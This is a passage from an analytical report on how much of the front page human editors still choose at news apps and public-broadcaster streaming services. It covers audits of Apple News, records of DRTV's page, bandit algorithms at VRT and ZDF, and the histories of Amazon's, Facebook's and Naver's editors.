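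To compare topics, Bandy and Diakopoulos looked for phrases that were much more common in one section's headlines than in the other's. These included "affordable care act", "border wall" and "brexit deal" in the editors' section, and "kate middleton", "justin bieber" and "florida man" in the algorithm's. This is weaker evidence than the source counts, because most of the editors' distinctive phrases appeared fewer than ten times in two months, and the method doesn't measure what share of each section was about policy or celebrities. The editors may also have avoided stories that were already trending.

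The Trending Stories were not personalised. The simulated phone showed the same list in all 50 state capitals, and screenshots from 83 users contained nothing unusual once the researchers allowed for delays in updating. So the audit compared editors' choices with a shared list of popular stories, whereas the German study compared them with personalised recommendations. Another difference is that a news app has no films to promote.

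These differences make it hard to say how much of the contrast between the two audits the editors caused. But the editors do seem to have had different aims. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, presented human selection as a way to keep out content that exists only to enrage people, and the staff described their job as following what was important in the news. Public streaming services were using their banners to compete with Netflix. A human-chosen slot protects a goal only if the people who fill it pursue that goal. If they aim to attract as many viewers as possible, they may pick much the same programmes as an engagement ranking would, or even more entertainment.

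### Later counts of Apple News

The 2019 audit is now dated, and later audits have mostly counted the politics of the outlets rather than the topics of the stories. AllSides, which rates the political leanings of news outlets, examined 166 articles from the two sections between 6 and 19 October 2025. Half came from outlets it rates as left or leaning left, and 2% came from outlets on the right. AllSides did not test whether the imbalance was intentional.

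Another AllSides audit, summarised on the company's *Apple News* page, counted the sections separately. Outlets on the left made up 66% of the editors' section and 39% of the algorithm's. However, 29% of the outlets in the algorithm's section had no rating, compared with 13% in the editors'. Among rated outlets, the left's shares were about 75% and 56%. An outlet's leaning is also a crude guide to the slant of an article about a storm or a football match.

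The Media Research Center, a conservative group, then reported that none of 620 top stories in January 2026 came from a conservative outlet. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to Cook about the report, urging corrective action, according to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026). Tani's *Apple News’ political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* (2026) criticises the count for classing *The Wall Street Journal* as centrist despite its right-leaning opinion pages, and for ignoring that users can choose which outlets to follow.

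The group later claimed a small success on its own website, NewsBusters, where *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) reports eight articles from right-leaning outlets among the top stories after the letter became public. So few articles could easily be a coincidence. But political pressure could change which stories editors choose without changing the share of slots they fill, and an audit that counted only whether an editor or an algorithm filled each slot would miss this. In December 2026 the FTC was again facing calls to investigate Apple News, according to AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026), which attributes the apparent bias to the group's research methods.

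## Records of how the human share of the page has changed

The longest record for judging whether human-chosen slots survive covers DRTV, the streaming service of the Danish public broadcaster DR, whose front page researchers have recorded since 2019. There is less evidence for newspapers. Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that algorithms help fill nearly half of the New York Times home page, but without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether that share has changed.

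Editors can lose influence over a page in several ways. The service may give their slots to an algorithm, or leave the slots unchanged while viewers spend more of their time elsewhere on the page. Editors may also stop picking programmes and instead write rules for software that picks them. A count of hand-filled slots would show only the first of these changes.

### DRTV before personalisation

For *Curation of a Personalized Video on Demand Service*, Lassen and Sørensen (2021) recorded DRTV's front page on 337 days between 1 March 2019 and 1 March 2020. The page had a top banner above 17 to 25 rows of programmes, and editors filled most of the rows wholly or partly by hand. The page held about 334 items on an average day, nine of them in the banner. If six items in each row fit on the screen, a viewer who never scrolled sideways could see about 28% of the items.

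The human share of positions was therefore very high, but this did not give every part of DR's remit a regular place at the top. Programmes from DR's main channel were in the banner on 321 of the 337 days, those from its youth channel, DR3, on 277, and those from its culture channel on only 80. DR stopped broadcasting DR3 as a television channel around the end of 2019 and needed the front page to keep the brand visible. Culture was not a high priority for the company, and the editors followed the company's priorities.

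DR launched personalised recommendations in April 2020, a month after this record ends, so the record provides a baseline but can't show the effects of personalisation. The new software could build whole rows for each viewer, but DR at first used it in only a few rows. In some of these, an editor chose the programmes and the algorithm sorted them for each viewer, though the editor could lock the first one or two in place.

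This caution was only partly a matter of principle. DR had labelled its programmes for budgeting and public service reports, and the labels were often too broad for an algorithm to use. The system also had performance problems. About 40% of users declined cookies, which made recommendations less precise for them and lowered their quality for everyone else.

### Eleven more rows

*Not That Personal* (2026), an article in *Television & New Media*, tested six public streaming services. It found that by November 2023, a DRTV account with several weeks of viewing was shown eleven rows that a new account was not. The top banner was the same on every DRTV account, so DR had not personalised its most prominent positions.

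The extra rows could still lower the human share even if editors kept all their slots. If a fresh page had 22 hand-picked rows, about DRTV's average in 2019 and 2020, adding eleven automated rows would reduce the human share of rows from 100% to 67%. The real fall was probably smaller, because some of the original rows were already partly automated and editors may have helped create some of the new ones, which had titles such as "Strong Danish documentaries". The effect on viewing also depends on where the new rows went.

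DRTV has since made login compulsory. The Reuters Institute reports that Danish public broadcasters and private media are introducing such logins to collect their own data about users. Compulsory login probably makes it easier for DRTV to recognise viewers who would once have declined cookies and seen a page much like everyone else's.

Compulsory login also makes it harder for outsiders to keep a record. Sørensen (2025), in *Performance Indicators for Public Service VoD*, extended the DRTV series to 1,731 days and added 19 other public services in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Czechia. He captured the pages without logging in, so the data should contain no personalised rows. If the human share is falling mainly because services are adding such rows, this method would miss the decline.

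In the series, more than a tenth of the titles on DRTV's front page appeared there twice on the same day, so a count of positions can include an editor's favourite programme twice. DRTV's programmes also stayed on the front page much longer than those of the other services, which matters for the count because a hand-picked item that nobody has reconsidered for months is human-chosen only in a weak sense.

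### The news row on two Danish services

Tracking one kind of programme over time can show whether editors keep making room for something the remit requires. In *The role of news content on Danish broadcasters' streaming services*, Cores-Sarría, Andersen and Heiselberg (2024) followed the row of news programmes on DRTV and TV 2 Play. The Danish state owns both services, but TV 2 Play relies on subscriptions and advertising. The researchers took screenshots on one random weekday per quarter from January 2020 to January 2023, for a total of 13 days for each service.

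In January 2020, DRTV's news row was 19th from the top. By April, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it was second, and it was third on all eleven later dates. TV 2 Play's news row was fourth or fifth until April 2022, then sixth, fifth and seventh. Both pages had between 18 and 30 rows, so even seventh place was in the upper half.

DRTV's news row moved up the page in the same months that DR introduced personalised recommendations, so introducing an algorithm doesn't have to push news down. No specific rule kept the row there, since DR's contract with the state requires it to offer news online but not to give news a particular prominence on DRTV. DR could have moved the row back down once the emergency had passed, but left it in place for nearly three years.

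The decline at TV 2 Play is less certain because the evidence for it is three or four screenshots. Commercial funding is a plausible cause. *The changing role of a video-on-demand service* (2023), a study of TV 2's schedulers, found that the streaming service changed which content they prioritized, and that the business model was an underlying influence throughout. But with only one service of each kind, the effect of funding is hard to separate from that of other differences between DR and TV 2.

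The rest of the data doesn't show a simple contrast between a public service that protects news and a commercial one that neglects it. "Hard" news here means subjects such as politics, the economy and public health, rather than sport, celebrities and personal stories.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in the top banner, DRTV | 3.6% | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| News in the top banner, TV 2 Play | 4.2% | 6.7% | 21.4% |
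| Hard news in the news row, DRTV | 97% | 82% | 87% |
| Hard news in the news row, TV 2 Play | 70% | 73% | 94% |

TV 2 Play had more news in its banner than DRTV in every year, and its news row became more serious as it moved down the page. However, only 22 of the 211 banner items were news, and more than a third of TV 2 Play's news items were advertisements for its own news channel. The rise in 2022 may also reflect events more than policy, because Russia invaded Ukraine that February and Denmark held a general election in November.

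Cores-Sarría and colleagues used clean browsers and new profiles to get a neutral version of each page. This makes pages from different dates comparable, but it doesn't show where the news row appeared for regular viewers. If DRTV placed some of its eleven extra rows above the news, regular viewers would have found the news row well below third place.

Editors at both companies were also making room for lighter programmes. *Showcasing reality content on the front page*, a three-year comparison of four services in Denmark, found that DRTV and TV 2 Play displayed reality shows more prominently than their commercial rivals Netflix and Viaplay did. The human share of a page can therefore stay stable while the page moves towards entertainment.

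### Six services in one week

*Not That Personal* used test accounts on DRTV, the BBC's iPlayer, VRT MAX and RTBF Auvio in Belgium, RaiPlay in Italy and TVP VOD in Poland. On each service, the researchers used one account to watch quiz and game shows, one for crime series and one for documentaries. They watched nothing on a fourth, the control account. They trained the three viewing accounts for several weeks, watching at least two or three programmes a week and marking programmes as favourites. They then took daily screenshots from 13 to 19 November 2023, the same week as the top-banner counts by Bruun and colleagues.

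They called personalisation strong if a viewing account differed from the control account in three ways: it had a different top banner, extra rows that matched what it had watched, and different programmes that suited its tastes in the rows both accounts shared. They called it light or absent if, for example, the banner stayed the same, few programmes changed, or the extra rows had nothing to do with the account's viewing.

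| Service | Extra rows | What the viewing accounts saw |
|---|---|---|
| BBC iPlayer | 4 | A different banner and rows close to each account's genre, though less so for quiz shows |
| DRTV | 11 | The same banner as the control account; some rows matched, but the crime and documentary accounts looked much alike |
| VRT MAX | 3 to 5 | A different banner from the control account, but the same one on all three |
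| RaiPlay | 3 | Rows only loosely connected to what the account had watched |
| TVP VOD | 1 | Recommendations unrelated to what the account had watched |
| RTBF Auvio | 0 | Few changes, apart from rows for unfinished and favourite programmes |

Only iPlayer met all three conditions. Some of the other services looked more personalised than they were. RaiPlay showed every account a row for people who had watched the drama *Mare fuori*, though none of the accounts had watched it. *Streaming af public service tv i platformenes tid*, a Danish policy brief from the same project (PSM-AP), rates personalisation as low on four of the six services, medium on one and fairly high on one.

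The article concludes that editorial choice still dominates, even on iPlayer, and its 36 interviews with managers, editors and analysts support this. None of the six organisations expected algorithms to replace editors, and DRTV's head of publishing described sometimes going against user demand "because we are a public service provider".

The screenshots are weaker evidence for the conclusion, because they measure personalisation rather than human choice. An automatic list of the most popular programmes looks the same to everyone, so the test cannot distinguish it from a row that an editor filled. The accounts also had short histories. Someone who has used a service for years might see a page that differs much more from the control account's.

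Some of the reasons for the light personalisation also give little assurance that human-chosen slots will last. RTBF's director of research said the company wanted to match the big commercial services but lacked the means. Rai cited the need for consistent labels across its catalogue, and the BBC said its catalogue was too small to lead viewers down a rabbit hole. TVP limited personalisation on principle, to protect its users' data. Where money and labels are the obstacle, the human share may fall as recommendation software gets cheaper and better. All six organisations were working towards more personalisation.

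iPlayer has already moved in that direction. *Not That Personal* cites an earlier study by Kelly, with data from 2018 to 2021, that found the personalised and unpersonalised versions of iPlayer remarkably similar. By November 2023 they clearly differed, as they still did when Benest and colleagues tested the service in spring 2025.

### A bandit in the top banner

The article reports that, since the screenshots were taken, DRTV has made login compulsory, RaiPlay has introduced a new algorithm that personalises more, and TVP has begun to develop recommendation engines. The change most relevant to human-chosen slots is at VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, which now uses a bandit algorithm to help choose what appears in its top banner.

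A bandit is an algorithm that learns which item to show by trying the alternatives. One common version keeps a range of plausible click rates for each programme. Each time someone opens the page, it draws one rate at random from each range and shows the programme with the highest draw. A new programme has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is shown. The range narrows as people click on the programme or ignore it, and a programme that gets few clicks is shown less and less. A contextual bandit also uses information about the viewer, such as age group or past viewing, so it can show different programmes to different people.

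How much control VRT's editors have lost depends on where the candidates come from. If editors supply ten programmes and the bandit decides which one leads, the banner is no longer a set of human-chosen slots but an editorial pool, and an important programme that few people click on will soon lose its place. If the candidates come from the whole catalogue, editors have lost control of the banner altogether. Either way, VRT's contract for 2026 to 2030 requires it to use algorithms and other tools to guide people towards varied media use.

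The change would be almost invisible in most page records. A banner usually contains few items (at DRTV, less than 3% of the page's total), so automating all of it would hardly alter the human share of positions. And if VRT's bandit showed every viewer the same winning item at a given moment, a repeat of the 2023 test would find the banner unpersonalised, even though no editor had chosen the order.

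Other broadcasters are interested in the method. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, held an event on bandits at VRT, ZDF in Germany and NRK in Norway. Its website lists a presentation from VRT, *Multi-armed bandits for recommender optimization* (Degryse, 2025).

### ZDF's aim of near-complete automation

ZDF, one of Germany's two main public broadcasters, was not among the six services and has been much more willing to automate. *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023), a set of slides from September 2023, gives the goal for ZDF's streaming service as "mostly complete automation and personalization", within its public service remit. Automatic recommendations already generated half of the viewing volume that came from the start page. About 60% of the service's smart TV users clicked on personalised recommendations.

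The 50% figure measures attention, so it could describe pages with very different shares of editor-chosen positions. If editors filled 20% of the positions and drew half of the viewing, each of their positions would attract four times as much viewing as an automated one. Each would attract less than half as much as an automated one if editors filled 70% of the positions. The figure also excludes viewing that began with a search or on another page.

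Grün describes two projects in which a bandit algorithm took over choices that people had been making. One automated a row of newly available programmes on ZDFinfo, ZDF's documentary channel, which editors had been filling by hand. The bandit chose from new programmes and those that editors were promoting, and ZDF compared it with the editors' version in an A/B test. ZDF also wanted to evaluate bandits as recommenders and to use their exploration to improve its scores for public service values.

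The other project, the "personalised stage", combined editors' picks in the top banner with automated positions, which a contextual bandit filled for groups of users rather than for individuals. ZDF hoped to give new users a varied selection and regular users some surprises. In the first results, the automated positions showed 150 different items a day and got many clicks for their place on the page.

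An editor who shows everyone the same programme would struggle to fit 150 items a day into a few positions. But as at Aftenposten, variety across the whole audience is weak evidence of variety for any one person. If ZDF divided its viewers into 30 groups and showed each group a different five crime series a day, it could reach 150 items without offering anybody a varied banner.

Grün does take the remit seriously as a technical problem. The slides ask whether the recommendations comply with it and translate it into four measures:

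- coverage, the proportion of the catalogue that the system recommends
- novelty, how often it recommends niche programmes
- diversity, how varied the recommended programmes are
- serendipity, how often it recommends something outside a viewer's known interests

These four measures are better than clicks alone, and a system that has to score well on all of them can less easily show only hits. But none of them measures importance. A system could recommend obscure films, old concerts and gardening programmes to people who had never watched them, and score well on every measure without showing anyone the news. ZDF's remit also includes information and a balanced service, which need their own measures or an editor.

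ZDF was still working on bandits in 2025, when Kiltz (2025) presented *Contextual multi-armed bandits* at a European Broadcasting Union event. TV Kompas, a Czech trade site, reports in *ZDF experimentuje s novým uspořádáním svého streamingového portálu* ("ZDF experiments with a new layout for its streaming portal") that ZDF has also replaced its online library, which followed the structure of its television channels, with a streaming portal that sorts content more by individual preference.

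In 2026, ZDF's online services were going through a three-step test, the procedure by which a German broadcaster's supervisory council reviews new or substantially changed online services. In its submission, *Stellungnahme ZDF Drei Stufen Test* (2026), D64 welcomes Streaming OS, a joint project between ZDF and its fellow public broadcasters ARD and Deutschlandradio. If they come to share recommendation software, a decision on how much to automate could affect most of German public broadcasting at once. But the 50% figure still dates from 2023, so it cannot show how far ZDF has moved towards its goal.

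ZDF's figures are compatible with the conclusion of *Not That Personal*, because editors could choose most of the programmes on a page while algorithms generated half of the viewing. The six organisations expect editors to keep the leading role, but ZDF's plans show that not every public broadcaster shares that expectation.

### Losing attention and writing rules

*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week test on ARD's streaming service. About 109,000 registered users were randomly assigned to different versions of one recommendation list. They clicked on 1.2% of the items from an editors' list and on 3.6% to 3.9% of the items chosen by three personalising algorithms. If human-chosen items held half the positions and these rates stayed the same, they would get about 25% of the clicks.

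That probably understates what editors can do. Nobody updated the editors' list during the test, and each user saw a random part of it, in no deliberate order. Almost all the programmes on it were very popular, so many users may already have come across them elsewhere on the service. Programmes chosen at random got 0.95%, not much less than the editors' list.

The move from picking programmes to writing rules is harder to measure, because what counts as a human choice can be unclear. Take a row on DRTV for which an editor has selected 20 programmes and locked the first two, while the algorithm orders the rest. The row is entirely human when measured by selection, but when measured by position it has only two human-chosen slots out of 20, or two out of the six that a viewer sees without scrolling. The other 18 programmes are an editorial pool, and some may never appear on a given viewer's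 screen.

DR kept its editors involved in this change by putting personalisation in its scheduling department, where a specialist set up the rows with DRTV's editors. They expected the output to be as good as an editor's own selection. Staff did not need to understand every step of the algorithm as long as they could inspect its output. Such inspection is feasible for a few rows, but when every viewer gets a different page, editors can check only a sample and have to rely on the rules for the rest.

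Rules are not necessarily weaker protection than slots. A rule that puts the news third on every page would reach viewers who would miss a hand-picked story in a lower row, and it would apply at night and at weekends. But a rule can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone, and an editor who no longer chooses programmes every day may be slower to notice when the results become odd.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these changes is under way. According to PSM-AP, the broadcasters it studied publish no detailed data on how they fill their pages, and none of their countries has an official archive of the services' pages and catalogues. The project recommends that Danish politicians require broadcasters to report on what they prioritise, how they personalise and how they use personal data, and that the Royal Danish Library archive the services.

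Such reports would need to record who or what filled each position, and how much viewing it drew. None of the seven indicators that Sørensen proposes for comparing services does this. They cover such things as page size, repeated titles and how long programmes stay. Sørensen also asks whether editors would try to game the indicators if managers used them as benchmarks, and publishing the human share would raise the same concern. A broadcaster could increase its human share by adding hand-picked rows at the bottom of the page, where hardly anyone would see them.

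## Case histories of commercial platforms that cut or kept human editors

Public broadcasters have mostly automated their pages one row at a time. Some commercial platforms, which had no public service remit to restrain them, have moved faster. Amazon, Facebook and the South Korean portal Naver all took choices away from their editors, while Apple kept editors in charge of the top of its news app.

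These histories are a biased sample. If a hundred sites replaced their editors and five soon published something absurd, newspapers would write about the five. Amazon's story is well known partly because one of its editors wrote a memoir, and Facebook's because a hoax appeared within days of the change. Companies that made the same change without incident are missing, so the cases are better evidence of how editors lose their slots than of what usually happens afterwards.

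### Amazon's book editors

Amazon began selling books online in 1995. In its early years, staff wrote essays about books, interviewed authors and suggested what to read. One of them, James Marcus, was responsible for the home page for a long time, according to a review of his memoir *Amazonia* on the website Complete Review.

Around the end of 1999, the personalization team began to replace the editors' suggestions with recommendations that software calculated from each customer's history. The team had a sign on its wall saying that John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, died in the end. The New Yorker's *Cheap Words* (2014) recounts how author interviews became rarer and customers' reviews, which cost the company nothing, replaced the in-house essays. Tim Appelo, the entertainment editor at the time, said that even a perfect reviewer "would not beat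 even those rather crude early algorithms".

Amazon judged features by their effect on sales. Greg Linden (2006), who worked on recommendations there, described on his blog how he built a prototype that suggested extra items based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president of marketing feared it would distract people from paying, and managers told Linden to stop. He prepared an online test anyway. The feature won by such a wide margin that Amazon was losing noticeable amounts of money without it, and the company launched it.

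Linden's story shows how Amazon settled arguments, though it doesn't involve editors and includes no figures. He writes that even top executives found it hard to block a test, and that "measurement must rule". A sales test could settle the vice-president's objection. An editor might have objected that automated picks would make the shop duller, or that customers would stop coming across unfamiliar writers. The editor could have been right and still lost the argument, because the damage might not have appeared in sales during the test.

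A test of one position can also miss sales that depend on the whole site. Suppose a slot accounts for 5% of Amazon's sales and automating it raises those sales by a quarter, so total sales rise by 1.25%. Any customers who visit because they like the editors' writing are in both groups of the test, so it doesn't count them as a benefit of having editors. Removing all the editors would cancel the gain if it drove away about 1.2% of customers, assuming they spend as much as everyone else.

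Amazon apparently didn't think the editors had that kind of value. The New Yorker reports that the editors made the site more interesting and easier to navigate but did not bring in more customers. It gives no evidence for this, and customers' reasons for choosing a shop are hard to measure. Still, Linden and Marcus, who were on opposite sides of the change, agree on its direction.

Amazon is a weak example of drift, though, because its goal was to sell books, whereas a newspaper's sales are only a proxy for its goal. An automated recommendation that sells more books serves Amazon's goal better, whatever its effect on literary culture.

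Amazon's editors lost their role gradually. In March 2002, Edelman still considered their promotion of books worth measuring in a Harvard undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Editorial Discretion Book Promotion on Sales at Amazon.com*. By 2008, the site used eighteen kinds of recommender system, according to a study that Muenchrath cites in *Selling Books with Algorithms* (2024).

Commercial pressure affected Amazon's automated recommendations too. According to The New Yorker, Amazon demanded ever larger promotional fees from publishers, who knew that the recommendation algorithms would stop favouring them if they refused. Customers therefore couldn't assume that the algorithms recommended a book only because similar customers had liked it.

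Muenchrath shows that algorithms remain central to how Amazon sells books. The company now sells roughly half of the books Americans buy, but she cautions that nobody can tell how much of its success is due to algorithms. Low prices, a huge selection and convenience also helped, and all three were improving while the editors lost influence. It is unclear how many slots on the site people still fill.

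### Facebook's Trending section

Facebook's Trending section listed news topics beside the main feed. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reports that journalists had curated it since its launch in 2014. In the spring of 2016, the technology site Gizmodo reported that these journalists were suppressing conservative topics.

These editors were faulted for political unfairness, rather than for clicks or cost. On Friday 26 August 2016, Facebook announced that an algorithm would select the topics instead. By the following Monday, the section had promoted a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. Another topic, #McChicken, led users to stories about a video of a man using a McDonald's sandwich in a sex act, according to the Associated Press report *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016).

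Facebook kept some people in the process when it removed its editors, so the case is a less simple lesson about removing editors than many accounts suggest. The company said that people would still weed out topics that did not refer to real news events. Its example, quoted in Fortune (2016), was #lunch, which people around the world discuss every day but which isn't news.

People had moved from choosing topics to a form of final override, which failed. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* reports that Facebook told CBS News its editors had mistaken the Kelly story for a real one before they realised the error. The hoax stayed up for a few hours, according to IBTimes UK.

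The #lunch example suggests a reason. A reviewer who asks whether a topic concerns a news event will reject lunch, but a report that a famous presenter has lost her job looks like a news event even if it is false, and checking it takes a journalist's time. The #McChicken topic is harder to excuse, since it doesn't seem to concern a news event.

More false stories followed. In October, Fortune (2016) reported that the section had also promoted a story from a website that spread a hoax about the September 11 attacks. The Washington Post began recording the trending topics every hour only after the change, so its records don't measure how often false stories had appeared under the editors. People were also making up a lot of political news in the months before the presidential election. The editors' absence is a plausible cause of the errors, but the timing makes it look more certain than it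 is.

The hoax's later spread is more relevant to whether a human-chosen slot protects the rest of a feed. Facebook removed the Kelly story from Trending and apologised. On 10 September, a Facebook page called Conservative 101 posted a story with almost the same headline, which had 13,000 reactions and 2,700 shares by late October (Poynter, 2016). People at Facebook had already identified the story as false, but that judgement applied only to Trending, a small section of the site, and the story continued to spread in posts elsewhere.

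By the same reasoning, even if the original journalists had kept every hoax out of Trending, all of them could still have circulated in the main feed. Facebook closed Trending in 2018.

### Naver's headline pages

In 2023, 66% of South Koreans reached online news mainly through search engines and news aggregators, and only 6% mainly went directly to publishers' sites and apps. Choi, Jeon and Oh report these figures in *News Selection by News Aggregators*, a study of the two biggest portals, Naver and Daum. The portals show articles on their own pages, so whoever chooses the headlines has great influence over what the country reads.

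In 2015, editing teams at the portals still made most of these choices. Choi and colleagues grouped that year's newspaper articles by subject, kept only subjects with at least ten articles, and checked which articles had appeared on the portals' headline pages. In the table below, originality measures how little an article copied from others on the same subject.

| | Articles the portals selected | Articles they passed over |
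|---|---|---|
| Hard news | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| Soft news | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Carried a reporter's name | 90.8% | 72.7% |
| Labelled as exclusive | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Average originality | 36.6% | 28.0% |

By these figures, the portals selected about one in 53 hard news articles and one in 1,100 soft ones. Their selections look far more serious than those of the German and British streaming editors who filled their banners with entertainment.

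The contrast may be misleading, however. The portals' headline pages carried 147,000 articles that year, but the table covers only 13,573 of them. It omits subjects with fewer than ten articles, and the portals may have put celebrity news and sport on other pages. Daum also introduced a personalising algorithm on its mobile page in June 2015, so editors did not make the entire selection.

On average, the first article the portals' editors picked on a subject was the eleventh that newspapers had published about it. Newspapers gained almost no advantage from being first with a story, so they had a strong incentive to copy others. Choi and colleagues suggest that the portals recognised a subject's importance only after many newspapers had covered it, and then preferred the most recent articles to the earliest.

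On days when the portals' selection was more original, readers spent longer reading but did not click more. This is a correlation, and other things about those days may explain it. If it holds, an algorithm trained on clicks would get no signal to favor original reporting, while one trained on reading time might.

In October 2017, Naver's chief executive, Han Seong-sook, apologised after the company manipulated the placement of an article unfavourable to South Korea's professional football league. The following April, a scandal broke over a blogger known as Druking, who allegedly used a computer program to manipulate opinions online. The Korea Times (2018) describes both events as background to the distrust of Naver, although the Druking affair did not concern the choice of headlines.

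People had long accused the portals' editing teams of political bias too. In *The Political Slant of Web Portal News*, published by the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, Choi concluded that the accusation lacked objective evidence. He advised caution about replacing the teams with algorithmic feeds, because personalised news might polarise readers and help false stories spread.

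An earlier edition of the Reuters Institute's *South Korea* page reported that Naver had promised its recommendations would soon rely completely on algorithms and that it would open the algorithms to public scrutiny. From 2019 its AI system, AiRS, handled both news recommendation and editing, according to Park and Chae, who study the ethics of such systems. When members of parliament asked Han in 2020 whether people were still involved, she replied that "editing is done by algorithms created by developers", Asia Economy reported.

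In 2019 Naver tested a mobile app that dropped the default selection by staff and algorithms and asked users to pick the news brands they wanted, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Korea* (2019). Naver also gave publishers tools to arrange their own pages within the portal. According to Buaeri's *Naver Launches 'Review Committee' to Verify News Algorithm*, by the time Naver appointed a second committee to review its algorithms, its main news service was an edition that media companies edited and users subscribed to, while algorithms ran sections such as "MY News" and news search.

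Editors at the publishers still filled many positions, but Naver's staff no longer did. The number of human-chosen slots could have stayed the same, but there was no longer a single group of editors comparing the day's stories from every newspaper and choosing between them. A publisher that edits its own panel also competes with dozens of others for the same readers, which probably gives it a stronger reason to chase clicks than Naver's staff had.

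Naver made a similar trade when it replaced its list of the ten most-viewed articles with each outlet's most-viewed article, showing five of 71 outlets at a time (Asia Economy, *Naver, Plagued by 'News Intervention Controversy,' Finally Abolishes 'Most Viewed News'*). Each outlet had an equal chance of appearing, about 7% per draw, regardless of its size. This worked like an exposure minimum for outlets and stopped a few of them from taking over the list. But clicks still determined which article represented each outlet, so a newspaper's investigation would stay off the list if its celebrity gossip had drawn more readers.

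The changes did not end the accusations. In November 2018 an outside review board had found it "structurally impossible for administrators to intervene" in Naver's algorithm. That finding may have addressed the charge that staff moved stories by hand, but it could not address complaints about the formula itself.

Such a complaint came after Naver changed its formula in 2021 to rank affiliated outlets separately instead of merging them under one brand. A politician from the party then in government claimed that the change had raised the broadcaster MBC, which the party considered left-leaning, and lowered the right-leaning newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*. Asia Economy's *'News Algorithm' Standing at the Heart of Politics* reports that Naver denied manipulation. Whoever was right, a technical change in how outlets are counted can move them up or down without anyone choosing a story.

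Outside review had some influence on Naver's news algorithms. After the second review committee examined them from a journalistic point of view, Naver gave more weight to in-depth articles and announced plans for measures of diversity, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Launches 3rd News Algorithm Review Committee*.

No one knows how the switch affected the mix of topics. Choi and colleagues described the headline pages before the switch, and anyone with the portals' later pages could repeat their method for 2020. But the result would be hard to interpret, because Naver personalised its news, handed panels to publishers and changed its rankings within a few years. Comparing Naver with Daum, which began personalising earlier, might help separate the effects of these changes from changes in the news.

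The Reuters Institute's *South Korea* page for 2026 reports that portals such as Naver are still South Koreans' most widely used source of news, but that their use has fallen every year since 2021 as people turn to video. Meanwhile, human judgement has become more visible in the choice of outlets Naver carries. The committee that decided which outlets Naver could carry suspended its work in 2023 amid accusations of political bias, and Naver launched a restructured one in February 2026. In effect, its members approve an editorial pool of whole outlets rather than articles.

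### Why Apple could keep its editors

Apple chose human editors at about the time Facebook and Naver were automating. According to a New York Times profile summarised in Six Colors' *The human curators of Apple News*, about 30 former journalists around the world updated the Apple News app's leading stories for roughly 90 million regular readers. Lauren Kern, a former executive editor of *New York* magazine, led the team.

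Cost was not much of an obstacle. Each of those journalists served about 3 million readers. My guess is that employing one cost $200,000 a year. At that rate, the whole team would cost $6 million a year, or less than seven cents per reader. A news site with 100,000 readers and three editors would pay $6 per reader at the same rate.

The cost of editors stays low because every reader sees the same few stories, so a larger audience needs no more editors. Yahoo! Japan's national list worked the same way. *How Amazon Created a Personalized Store for Every Customer* (Schappell, 2021) explains that Amazon instead wanted a separate shop for every customer. No staff could choose books for millions of people individually. Editors are therefore more affordable for a service that needs a few good choices for everybody than for one whose value lies in matching each person's taste.

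Low cost can't be the whole explanation, since Facebook had far more users than Apple News and dropped its editors anyway. Apple earned most of its money from selling devices, so it could accept fewer clicks in a news app if the app made the iPhone more attractive, whereas Facebook sold advertising against the time people spent on its service. This difference probably mattered less for a small section like Trending than it would have for Facebook's main feed. A platform also doesn't need a business like Apple's to keep its editors, since Yahoo! Japan kept its editors while relying largely on advertising.

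Apple also had a reputational reason to keep its editors, who set it apart from its rivals at the time. The New York Times reported that Apple had largely avoided the news controversies that troubled Google, Facebook and Twitter, and considered its use of people a big part of the reason. The algorithmic Trending Stories section, which Bandy and Diakopoulos audited, also let Apple offer popular stories while its editors kept control of the leading positions.

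No one has properly tested any of these explanations. Apple has not published an experiment comparing its editors with an algorithm on clicks, subscriptions or device sales. Its editors may have kept their slots because they performed well by the company's own measures, or because Apple never made them compete with an algorithm, as Amazon did with its editors.

By 2026 the reputational advantage had become a risk. The complaints about the political leanings of Apple's top stories, and the Federal Trade Commission's letter to the company, resemble the accusations that preceded the cuts at Facebook and Naver. Apple may be tempted to cut its editors too. Naver's experience suggests that critics would then continue to argue about bias, but in a formula instead of a group of editors.

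## Interviews and observation of editors working with audience metrics

Editors who control the top of a page can still produce the same page as an engagement ranking if they learn to choose stories the way the ranking does. The home page editors at *The Globe and Mail* came close to this when they spent their days moving stories up and down according to the colour of a dot. Page records can show how often editors' decisions to move or keep stories match the click data, and fieldwork in newsrooms can show why editors make those decisions.

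### Clicks and later placement

The best-known page records are more than ten years old, from when live audience data was fairly new to newsrooms. They describe past practice, but few later studies have measured editors' behaviour as directly.

Lee, Lewis and Powers (2014), in *Audience Clicks and News Placement*, followed three American newspaper sites and found that clicks on a story affected its later placement, and that this effect grew as the day went on. They found no overall effect of placement on later clicks. This seems to conflict with readers' habit of clicking on whatever is at the top, so the method may have missed an effect.

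*On Metrics-Driven Homepages* (Zamith, 2016) covered two weeks. Surprisingly, when a story rose one place on the most-viewed list, it fell by an average of 0.15 places in prominence on the page. This average combines a positive effect at one site, a negative effect at another and no effect at the third.

Bright and Nicholls (2014), in *The Life and Death of Political News*, looked instead at how long editors left popular stories up. For six weeks, their software saved the front pages of the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Mirror* every 15 minutes, collecting 42,980 articles. About 12% of these appeared on their site's "most read" list. While on the list, an article was 26% less likely than other articles to lose its front-page link in the next 15 minutes. By a rough calculation from their figures, this would cut the chance of removal over three hours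 from about 19% to 15%.

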